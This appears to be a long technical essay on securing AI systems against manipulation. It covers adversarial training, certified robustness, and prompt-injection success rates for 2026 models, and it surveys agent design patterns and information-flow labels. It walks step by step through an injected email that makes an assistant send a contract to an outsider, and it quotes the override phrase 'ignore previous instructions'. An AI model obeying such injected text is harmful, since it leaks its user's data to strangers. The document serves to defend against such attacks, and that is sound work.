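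Noninterference is a property of such pairs of runs. Write *p* for the public inputs, *s* and *s′* for two possible values of the secret ones, and Out for everything an outsider can see. Then secrets don't interfere with public outputs if

Out(p, s) = Out(p, s′), for every p, s and s′

The same idea protects actions from manipulation. The condition is Act(t, u) = Act(t, u′), where *t* is the trusted inputs, such as the employee's request, *u* and *u′* are two versions of what strangers have written, and Act gives the protected actions. A tester can give the assistant the same request twice, change one stranger's email in between, and compare the recipients and attachments. If the system is deterministic, a single difference disproves noninterference, but it remains unproven even after a million matching pairs. If the model's output is random, the tester has to fix the random choices or compare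 how often each action occurs over many runs.

Some weaker properties sound similar to noninterference. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves noninterference for a programming language for agents and contrasts it with "explicit secrecy", which ignores what a program reveals through data-dependent choices. A program that looks for the merger and then sends one of two fixed replies, depending on what it finds, can satisfy explicit secrecy and still reveal the merger.

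Full noninterference, on the other hand, would make most assistants useless. A summary of the mail has to depend on the mail, and if the employee asks for a reply to whoever wrote about the invoice, even the recipient depends on it. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, therefore compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and safeguards but a model that never obeys untrusted content. The agent counts as relatively secure if the reference agent shares all of its leaks. This isolates the harm that injection adds, but a badly planned agent can still pass because the reference agent has the same plan.

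The older solution, called declassification, is to keep noninterference and write down the exceptions. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) says this makes the necessary exceptions explicit and auditable. It also mentions quantitative methods, which measure how much information gets out rather than only whether any does. Written exceptions seem more practical for an email assistant, because an auditor can read a list of them.

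### How often may it fail?

A deterministic guarantee covers every run that meets the assumptions. "The mail software refuses any recipient the employee hasn't approved" can be a deterministic guarantee, because ordinary code checks the recipient whatever the model outputs. Such guarantees tend to be narrow, because code can easily check an address but no short piece of code can check whether a summary is fair.

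A probabilistic guarantee only limits the chance of a violation, and its value against an adversary depends on where the randomness comes from. If officers open one bag in five at random, a smuggler faces a 20% chance of a search however the bag is packed. If the randomness is instead in which bags turn up, the smuggler can remove it by choosing the bag. Most guarantees in learning theory are of this weaker kind. Under its standard bounds, which Russell and colleagues call ε-δ bounds, a trained model's error rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. These bounds mostly assume that examples are drawn independently from a single distribution, an assumption that fails when a smuggler chooses the bag.

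Even a sound failure rate is a weak requirement if it applies to one attempt and the attacker can make many, like the smuggler with a private scanner. For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A system that stops 99% of attacks has *p* = 1%:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
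| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The email assistant's attacker can send 1,000 messages, so for that attacker a 99% defence is close to no defence.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the assistant always responds to a given message in the same way, repeating a failed message gains the attacker nothing, and the table overstates the danger. An attacker who learns from each failure succeeds more often than the table shows. Even without independence, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is at most *n* × *p*, provided that no attempt has more than probability *p* of success, whatever the attacker has learned from earlier ones.

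It is better to limit the chance of a breach across all the attempts an attacker can make, and to derive the limit for each attempt from that. To keep the chance of a breach over 1,000 messages below 1%, each message can have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. Demonstrating this by testing, with the usual 95% confidence, would take roughly 300,000 attacks without a single success. Few companies will run that test, which is a good reason to seek deterministic guarantees against the worst outcomes and set maximum success rates only for the rest.

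### Two requirements, and a sentence that isn't one

Contracts contain sentences like "The system shall be resilient against manipulation." An assessor can't fail a product on this requirement, because it doesn't specify an adversary and the supplier can say that any successful attack was out of scope. A legislator writing one rule for thousands of products may have no better option, but the buyer of a particular scanner can be more specific. The figures in the following versions are invented. A real buyer would set them according to the harm a failure could do.

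| | Luggage scanner | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | A smuggler who can test bags without limit on a private copy of the software, and can pack anything a passenger may legally carry around the pistol. The smuggler can't change the airport's software or the training data. | An outsider who knows the design, rehearses on a copy, and sends up to 1,000 messages in three months. The outsider can't change the employee's requests or the software that carries out tool calls. |
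| Property | Every bag with a pistol in it goes to a hand search, however the smuggler has packed it. | **Sending:** mail goes to a colleague only if the employee named or approved them, and to an outside address only after the employee has approved the full text. **Noninterference:** unless the employee approves the change, altering strangers' text never alters recipients or attachments. **Summaries:** no stranger's message changes what a summary reports from other people's mail. **Time:** every request ends within ten minutes. |
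| Permitted failure rate | Ordinary packing: 1 miss in 10,000 armed bags. Deliberate packing: 1 in 100. To test the second figure, a hired team studies the software for 30 days and packs 300 bags, and none may get through. | Sending, noninterference and time: no failures while the trusted parts work. Summaries: at most a 10% chance of a success over all 1,000 messages. To test this, a hired team runs 29 full campaigns, and none may succeed. |
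| Fallback | If the scanner fails its self-test or can't produce a clear image, officers search the bag by hand. If anyone finds an arrangement that works, officers search all bags by hand until a corrected scanner passes the same test. | If the software can't establish who chose a recipient, it saves a draft and asks the employee. If the log stops working, the assistant can read and summarise but can't send. |

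The failure rate a test must detect determines how many trials it needs. A checkpoint that let 1% of deliberately packed bags through would have only about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials without a failure. An assistant with a 10% chance of failure per campaign would have about the same chance of passing 29 campaigns. The hired team has to vary its methods, because 300 bags built around one trick provide little more information than a single trial.

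The Go results make it doubtful that a scanner alone could meet the figure for deliberate packing. But the property covers the whole checkpoint, so the airport can add a second scanner of a different type or more hand searches. The fallback also avoids relying on the scanner's confidence score, because KataGo's estimated chance of winning was high in games it was about to lose.

The summary property applies only to *other people's* mail because an outsider can always lie in their own message, and an accurate summary will repeat the lie. This part of the requirement depends most on the model, and the assistant is most likely to fail it. If it does, the company could have the assistant link every statement to its source message, or accept fewer messages from unknown senders, which reduces the attacker's budget. The company could also accept a 30% chance of failure, but someone would then have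 to record that figure and sign off on it.

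## Making the model itself harder to manipulate

The scanner and the email assistant are more likely to meet their requirements if attackers can't easily mislead the models inside them. Developers can train a model on attacks, and for image classifiers they can also prove that changes below a certain size won't alter the answer. For language models that read ordinary email, the evidence of resistance to attacks comes mostly from tests.

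### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training alters each training example, within the limits of the threat model, so that the current model does as badly on it as possible, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over θ of E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ], for (x, y) drawn from D

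where θ is the model's weights, δ is the alteration, S is the set of alterations the attacker may make, and L is the loss. Everything after "min over θ of" is the worst-case risk, so training searches for the weights that make the worst-case risk smallest.

Mądry and colleagues approximated the maximum with projected gradient descent, an attack that improves an alteration in small steps. One of their test sets was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, and they assumed an attacker who could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their procedure was as follows:

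1. Take a batch of training photographs and shift each one by a random amount within the limit.
2. Calculate, for every colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Move each value 2 levels in that direction, and bring back any value that has passed the limit. Do this seven times.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photographs, keeping the original labels.
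4. Take the next batch and attack the network again, since its new weights have different weaknesses.

The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test photographs and 45.8% after a 20-step version of the attack. With standard training, the same design correctly classified 95.2% of unaltered photographs. Mądry and colleagues got much better results on MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, where accuracy was 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

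Their variants that used less computation failed. When they trained against an attack that took one large step, the network adapted to the narrow range of alterations it produced and remained defenceless against the multi-step attack. When they trained a small network against the multi-step attack, it assigned every image to the same category. Robustness therefore requires both a thorough attack and a large network. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the computation required grows with the number of attack steps. Each step needs about as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so training with seven steps takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

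If the attack always found the true maximum, a low training loss would guarantee safety on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues had only experimental evidence that it came close. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the losses it reached were all similar. They concluded that other attacks using the same kind of gradient information would probably not find alterations that were much more damaging, but conceded that isolated ones could still exist.

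### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests adversarially trained image classifiers with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of the leaderboard's robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, and 75.28% under attack with the same 8-level limit that Mądry and colleagues used. This is much better than their 45.8%, especially as AutoAttack is a harder test. But the model still fails on about a quarter of the photographs when an attacker makes changes that a person would barely notice, and without an attack it is less accurate than the best ordinary model, which scores 99.5%.

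Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one exaggerates the downside of adversarial training, because the two may have different designs. Bunzel therefore also matched nearly every robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related design. The table gives averages for each group of models. CIFAR-100 has a hundred categories, and ImageNet is a much larger collection of full-sized photographs.

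| Test | Allowed change | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Points lost against a matched ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels per colour value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Total distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels per colour value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 4 levels per colour value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

Only two of the robust models beat their matched ordinary models, each by about 0.4 percentage points. Under the 8-level limit, the CIFAR-10 model that comes closest to the best ordinary score combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, and it still falls 4.3 points short.

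The loss of accuracy applies to every input, whether or not anyone is attacking. If an airport scanner lost 7.6 points of accuracy, a checkpoint screening 10,000 bags a day would misjudge about 760 more. Some of those errors would be missed pistols in ordinary packing, which the scanner requirement limits to 1 in 10,000. An airport that expects few skilled smugglers might protect passengers better by keeping the more accurate scanner and spending the money on random hand searches.

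More computing power is unlikely to close the gap soon. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimates that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations with the methods of the time, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available. It also found that people score only about 90%, because roughly one in ten attacked photographs no longer fits its original label. To score 100%, a classifier would therefore have to give some answers that people consider wrong.

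### Guaranteeing an answer by majority vote

A developer who has trained a model against one attack can't be sure that a better attack won't succeed. A certificate removes that doubt for every alteration to the input up to a stated limit, including ones nobody has thought of. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get a certificate for a classifier of any design, including networks too large for the other methods then available.

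Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. A small alteration can change how the model classifies one particular image, but it has little effect on the vote because the noise already spreads the copies across a wide range of variations on that image.

The size of the guarantee depends on how one-sided the vote is. Let σ be the strength of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then no alteration of length less than R can change the result, where

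R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. Since the runner-up can get at most 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), which never gives a larger R than the full formula.

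If the noise has σ = 0.5 and p_A is at least 99%, then R = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99), or about 1.16. No alteration shorter than that can change the answer.

The proof is based on the worst classifier that could have produced the same vote. Moving the image a distance *d* moves all its noisy copies with it, and some copies may then get a different answer. Cohen and colleagues show that the share of copies with the original answer is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), where Φ reverses Φ⁻¹. In the example, that minimum share falls from 99% to about 91% at a distance of 0.5 and about 63% at 1.0. It reaches 50% at 1.16, and beyond that distance the original answer could lose the vote. They also prove that the vote shares alone cannot certify a larger radius.

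Measuring p_A exactly would take infinitely many noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues instead classify 100 copies to guess the winning answer, then 100,000 more to calculate a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. For a bound of 99%, about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies have to give that answer.

This also limits the radius. Even if all *n* copies agree, we can conclude with confidence 1 − α only that p_A is at least α^(1/n). For 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, that is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993. Φ⁻¹ of this is about 3.81, so the radius can't exceed about 3.81σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5. Ten times as many copies would raise the limit only to about 4.35σ.

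The certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the attacker can't exploit this by choosing an unusual image, because the defender draws the noise afterwards.

Adding more noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet. "Certified accuracy" is the share of test images that the classifier classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one stated.

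| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, far too long for a queue of passengers. Classifying one without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure returns no answer when the vote among the copies is too close. This happened for 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can force this outcome by altering an image until the vote is nearly tied. If a checkpoint hand-searches every unclear bag, this would not help a smuggler, but it could help someone who wanted to overload the staff.

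### What a certificate leaves out

A radius of 1.16 is small. It would let an attacker turn one colour value from 0 to full brightness, but a change spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels could move each colour value by less than one level out of 255. Rotating the photograph by a few degrees changes far more than that, although people would still see the same picture. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which shifting only the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 photographs cut a network's accuracy to below 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories.

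The guarantee also doesn't cover a smuggler who puts a shoe on top of the pistol, because a new object changes thousands of colour values at once. A certificate for the scanner would rule out successful attacks that slightly edit the X-ray image on its way to the classifier, but the airport mostly has to defend against people who repack the bag.

A certificate guarantees that small changes to the image the scanner receives won't alter the model's answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the smuggler has already packed the bag so that the model classifies its image as "no weapon", the airport may get a valid certificate for that wrong answer.

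Smoothing with other kinds of noise can certify robustness to other sets of alterations. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes methods that allow larger changes in some directions than in others, as well as several results on the limits of smoothing. Adversarial training has a similar gap. According to the 2019 review, it protects mainly against the types of attack used in training. Both approaches require a mathematical description of the allowed alterations, and nobody has one that covers everything that could lie next to a pistol in a suitcase.

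Text is harder still, because deleting the word "not" from an email can reverse its meaning, while an attacker can reword an entire malicious instruction without changing its meaning. A defense that only covers changes to a limited number of letters or words would therefore miss most of the attacks that matter to the email assistant.

### Training a language model to rank instructions by source

Developers of language models can also search for successful attacks and train on them. They first have to decide what the model should do when instructions conflict, and they usually rank instructions by source. The developer's system prompt comes first and the user's request second, while text from emails, web pages and tools has no authority. The software marks each part of the input with its source. The trainers then build conflicts into the training examples. For example, they might have the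 model summarise an inbox that contains an email from someone asking for the latest contract, and reward it for writing the summary without sending the contract.

The training examples also have to include legitimate requests. If a user asks the assistant to deal with an email in which a colleague requests Monday's agenda, the assistant should send the agenda. A model trained only on malicious emails could learn to ignore every request in an email, which would make it safe but not very useful.

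Finding enough good attacks by hand is slow. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a language model that the company trained through self-play to write attacks, to help its developers find and fix weaknesses before a wider release. This resembles adversarial training, but it uses a language model to search for damaging inputs instead of the gradients that Mądry and colleagues used. OpenAI says its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that the tests can hardly measure further progress.

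Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it harder to manipulate. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times over. KataGo's developer similarly reported that practice on some variants of a weak position didn't teach the program to handle the rest.

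### Screening what goes in and what comes out

A screening classifier is a separate model that checks text for signs of an attack. It can examine each email before the main model reads it, and it can examine a reply or tool request before the software acts on it. The second check can catch an injection that looked harmless when it arrived.

The benefit of safeguards varies widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that single attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, working as a browser agent, succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. In a second article, it reports that attacks on the earlier Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface, had a 78.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts without safeguards and a 57.1% chance with them. The safeguards look almost sufficient in the first case, but in the second they look like only a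 modest obstacle to an attacker who keeps trying.

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that an improved set of classifiers and other measures cut the success rate of attacks on an earlier version of the browser agent to 1% against an adversary who adapted and combined several known techniques. The article describes 1% as a meaningful risk. It also says Microsoft pairs a detector called Prompt Shields with "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions.

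A filter that looks for known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", is much weaker than a trained classifier, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. But a trained classifier is also a model, and an attacker can look for inputs that fool both the classifier and the model it protects.

Classifiers also flag some harmless messages by mistake, and public figures for these false alarms are scarce. The harm they do depends mostly on how rare attacks are. In an invented example, suppose a company's assistants read 100,000 messages a day, 10 of which contain an injection, and the classifier catches 99% of the injections and flags 1% of the harmless messages. It will raise about 1,010 alarms a day, of which about 10 are real. Anyone who has to review them will soon stop looking closely, and if the software blocks flagged messages automatically, it will block about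 1,000 harmless ones every day. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would still leave about ten false alarms for every real one.

A classifier that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero, so a buyer should ask for both the attack success rate and the false-alarm rate, measured at the same setting.

Training the main model to refuse more can have a similar drawback. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, which describes the model's capabilities and safety tests, reports that it resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. On cybersecurity tasks in Anthropic's coding tool, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably, but it also wrongly refused more legitimate ones.

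### How often attacks succeeded in 2026

How often an attack succeeds depends heavily on the channel it comes through. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seldom failed against direct attacks, which come through the chat, but failed more often against indirect ones, which come through tools and outside content. The newer GPT-6 Sol shows the same pattern. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), an article on a little-known news site, reports that OpenAI gave the model's robustness as 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If those scores are the share of attacks that fail, indirect attacks, the kind an outsider would use against the email assistant, succeed almost 300 times as often as direct ones.

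Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, compares models from different developers on a set of indirect attacks from Gray Swan, a security company. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*). A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than at least one of 15 did against Opus 5.

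Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a comparison, but later results from Gray Swan itself are broadly similar. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of its safety tests on new models. The company collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its test items private so they don't end up in training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best on prompt injection, with Anthropic's models close behind.

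| Model | Attacks | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's, in Anthropic's July system card | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Same | 15 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Same | 15 | 43.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.3% |
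| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 2.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | Gray Swan's tracker | 15 | 94.3% |

The system card and the tracker may not use the same attacks, so the difference between Opus 5's 2.0% and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% means little. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% matters much more, because a company that switches models to save money could go from an assistant that resists most of these attacks to one that almost always fails, without changing anything else in its design.

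Other results for the same models vary by test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero successes in 129 would only make a true success rate above about 2.3% unlikely. Real attackers will also look for scenarios that the testers left out. PromptArmor, which sells AI security, built its *FrontierBreach* benchmark from long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. It claims that this is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's 2.5% contradicts that claim, but a model can clearly resist every attack on one test and fail on another.

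The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of test. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time in one attempt, 33.6% in ten and 63% in a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. The slower rise suggests that some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy ones and keep failing in the rest. A system that resembles the hard scenarios would be safer than the average, but its owner can't tell from the average whether it does.

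Developers differ in how many of these figures they publish. VentureBeat compared system cards from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for four settings and for repeated attempts. OpenAI reported one score for one setting, using known attacks, and Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. A buyer who needs a figure for a thousand attempts may have to commission the test.

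### Can the remaining risk become acceptable?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published the best-known argument for pessimism in December 2025. Its author is David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the centre's technical director for platforms research. (The agency withholds most surnames.)

SQL injection is an old attack on databases. Someone types a database command into a form on a website, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which carries it out. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models offer no place to make such a separation, because the model processes instructions and data alike as one sequence of text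 from which it predicts the next piece. Training a model to favour instructions, marking the data and detecting attacks are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology doesn't have.

He therefore compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". Its owner can make attacks rarer and less damaging, but should assume that some will succeed. He thinks a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate that. He fears that prompt injection will repeat the history of SQL injection, which led to large data breaches at Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government, according to The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*. The Record adds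 that attackers have already used prompt injection to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant.

Few people argue that training will eliminate prompt injection. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved. Schneier considers prevention impossible in the general case, but he also thinks developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. People still disagree about whether attacks can become rare enough to accept.

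Optimists point to the rate of improvement. On Gray Swan's test with 15 attempts, attackers' success rate against Anthropic's models fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5, about two months later. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who found this more exciting than the model's other test scores and called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". David C's argument explains why nobody can design a model that rules out injection, but it doesn't establish how rare successful attacks can become. A classifier has no built-in boundary between pistols and odd shapes either, but training still raised accuracy on attacked photographs from 45.8% to 75%.

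That comparison also partly supports the pessimists, since 75% is a poor result after so much research on small photographs with a precisely defined attacker. Not every new language model improves on the last, either. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% is almost the same as the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Attackers are improving too, according to Zico Kolter, who co-wrote the smoothing paper and is now Gray Swan's chief scientist. He warns that they now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions, iAfrica reports.

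The optimists seem right that training has helped, and an owner should choose a model with a 2% attack success rate over one with a 20% rate. Whether 2% is acceptable depends on what a successful attack can do. The email assistant's attacker may send 1,000 messages, or about 67 batches of 15. If each batch had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 74%. The true figure is probably lower, since repeated attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded less often than independence would predict, but it would have to be much lower to meet even the 10% limit for distorted summaries. A company might accept an occasional distorted summary, but the requirement for sending mail allows no failures while the trusted parts work, and a success rate measured on a sample of attacks cannot establish that the requirement is met.

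## Keeping untrusted data from giving orders

The email assistant has to meet its requirement for sending mail even if its model sometimes follows an injected instruction. It can do so if the software around the model makes that mistake harmless. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or anything outside it. The paper applies this principle to the agent's output too, since a link or image in a reply can send private data to an outsider's server.

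"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" considers it unlikely that a general-purpose agent built on today's kind of language model can give reliable safety guarantees. It therefore focuses on narrower agents that can be both useful and safe, and describes six patterns for building them, each of which makes some tasks impossible.

### Six patterns, starting with the strictest

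In the **action-selector** pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the result. A customer-service chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Text from third parties can't influence the model because it never reads any. The user can still ask for any action on the list, so the software has to check that the order belongs to that user. Developers also have to write every action in advance.

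The **map-reduce** pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model that has no tools and can answer only in a restricted form, such as yes or no. Ordinary code, or another model that sees only the restricted answers, then combines them. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. A malicious file can't affect what happens to any other file. Its author can get it classified as an invoice, but could have done that by writing a real invoice.

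With **plan-then-execute**, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads what its tools return. If an employee asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar invitation can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email. This becomes dangerous when the plan fixes the actions but leaves more of their details open. If an agent has committed only to finding and moving files, malicious data can still make it find the sensitive ones and move them to a public network drive.

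Simon Willison proposed the **dual LLM** pattern in 2023. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If the quarantined model extracts a paragraph from an email, ordinary software stores it under a name such as $VAR. The privileged model can then write "send $VAR to the boss" without seeing what $VAR contains, and the software inserts the text when it sends the message. The privileged model can choose each step as it works, which a fixed plan doesn't allow. But an attacker who fools the quarantined model controls the contents of $VAR, so if the agent uses $VAR as an email address, the attacker chooses the recipient.

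With **code-then-execute**, the model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models. This helps with a request like "tell my regular collaborators I'm away next week", because the program can loop over however many people it finds. The messages are as exposed as before, and so is the list of collaborators if strangers can get onto it by sending enough invitations.

**Context-minimization** deletes text from the model's input without restricting its actions, mainly to protect against the user. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the software deletes the customer's message, and the model then writes its reply from the query results. The customer can still influence the query, and an injection stored in the database can still influence the reply.

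### How labels combine, and what the software checks

A variable such as $VAR hides text from the privileged model, but the software must still track where the text came from and who may read it. Information-flow control does this by attaching a label to every piece of data. The trust part of the label is usually either "trusted" or "untrusted", and the secrecy part can be the set of people who may read the data.

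When the agent derives new data from old, the new label has to be at least as restrictive as each of the old ones. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For secrecy, only people who could read all of the sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one message, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, a summary of both is for Ben and Carl only:

{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ben, Carl, Dana} = {Ben, Carl}

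The same rule applies to what a language model writes. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the model's input influenced a given sentence, so the software gives the output the combined label of the whole input. This is a cautious choice, and it causes many of the method's drawbacks.

Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

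- **Trusted action.** A consequential call may go ahead only if its label is trusted, meaning that no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it or the arguments that the policy protects.
- **Permitted flow.** A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data, or Recipients ⊆ Readers(data).

The permitted-flow rule alone doesn't stop an injection. An outsider could still make the assistant send a colleague a false message, as long as the colleague was allowed to read everything in it. The trusted-action rule alone lets data go to people outside the data's list of readers, but only if the decision came from a trusted source. Companies often want this, since employees need to be able to share things on purpose.

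### One malicious email, with and without labels

Take the assistant's typical request, a summary of the week's project mail for the employee's manager, here called Dana. Eight messages mention the project. One is from an outsider and contains an instruction to send the latest contract to an outside address. If the assistant has no labels and its model falls for the injection, this happens:

1. The software gives the model the employee's request and a list of tools.
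2. The model asks for the project mail, and the software adds all eight messages to the model's input.
3. The model follows the outsider's instruction. It looks up the contract and writes a request to send it to the outside address.
4. The software receives a correctly formed request for a tool that the assistant is allowed to use, and sends the contract.

The model may then go back to the summary and give the employee what they asked for, leaving them no reason to look at the log.

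The simplest repair is to label the same agent's data as trusted or untrusted. The employee's request is trusted and the eight messages are untrusted, so everything the model writes after step 2 is also untrusted, because it has read those messages. The software then stops the attack by refusing to send the contract, but it also refuses to send the summary to Dana, so the task fails.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by combining labels with the dual LLM pattern:

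1. The software labels the employee's request as trusted.
2. The model asks for the project mail. The software stores the untrusted text in variables and shows the model only their names, so the model's own input remains trusted.
3. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise the variables. The quarantined model reads the outsider's instruction and may try to obey it, but it has no tools. The software stores its answer in a new variable and labels it untrusted.
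4. The model requests that the new variable go to Dana. The decision to send and the choice of recipient both came from trusted input, so the request passes the check. The company's policy allows the body to be untrusted.
5. The software fills in the summary and sends it.

The contract stays in the mailbox even if the model notices nothing suspicious. But the outsider's message may have made the quarantined model leave a colleague's warning out of the summary, or add an instruction for Dana to approve an invoice. Either change would violate the assistant's requirement for summaries.

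Adding the map-reduce pattern would fix most of this. A separate quarantined model would summarise each message, and ordinary code would list each summary under its sender's name, up to a length limit. A stranger could then distort only the summary of their own message. But the assistant could no longer merge repeated points or detect contradictions between messages.

### What FIDES blocked and what it cost

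FIDES trusts the user, the developer's instructions and the descriptions of the tools. If someone installs a third-party tool with malicious instructions in its description, those instructions reach the privileged model with a trusted label. FIDES also guarantees only explicit secrecy, so an outsider may still learn things by watching which tools the agent uses. Costa and colleagues accepted this weaker guarantee because full noninterference would in effect prevent the agent from sending anything public after reading anything secret.

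They tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated settings. They ran the agents on GPT-4o and paired each task with every attacker goal in its setting. They used a single fixed attack, the most effective one against GPT-4o according to AgentDojo's leaderboard.

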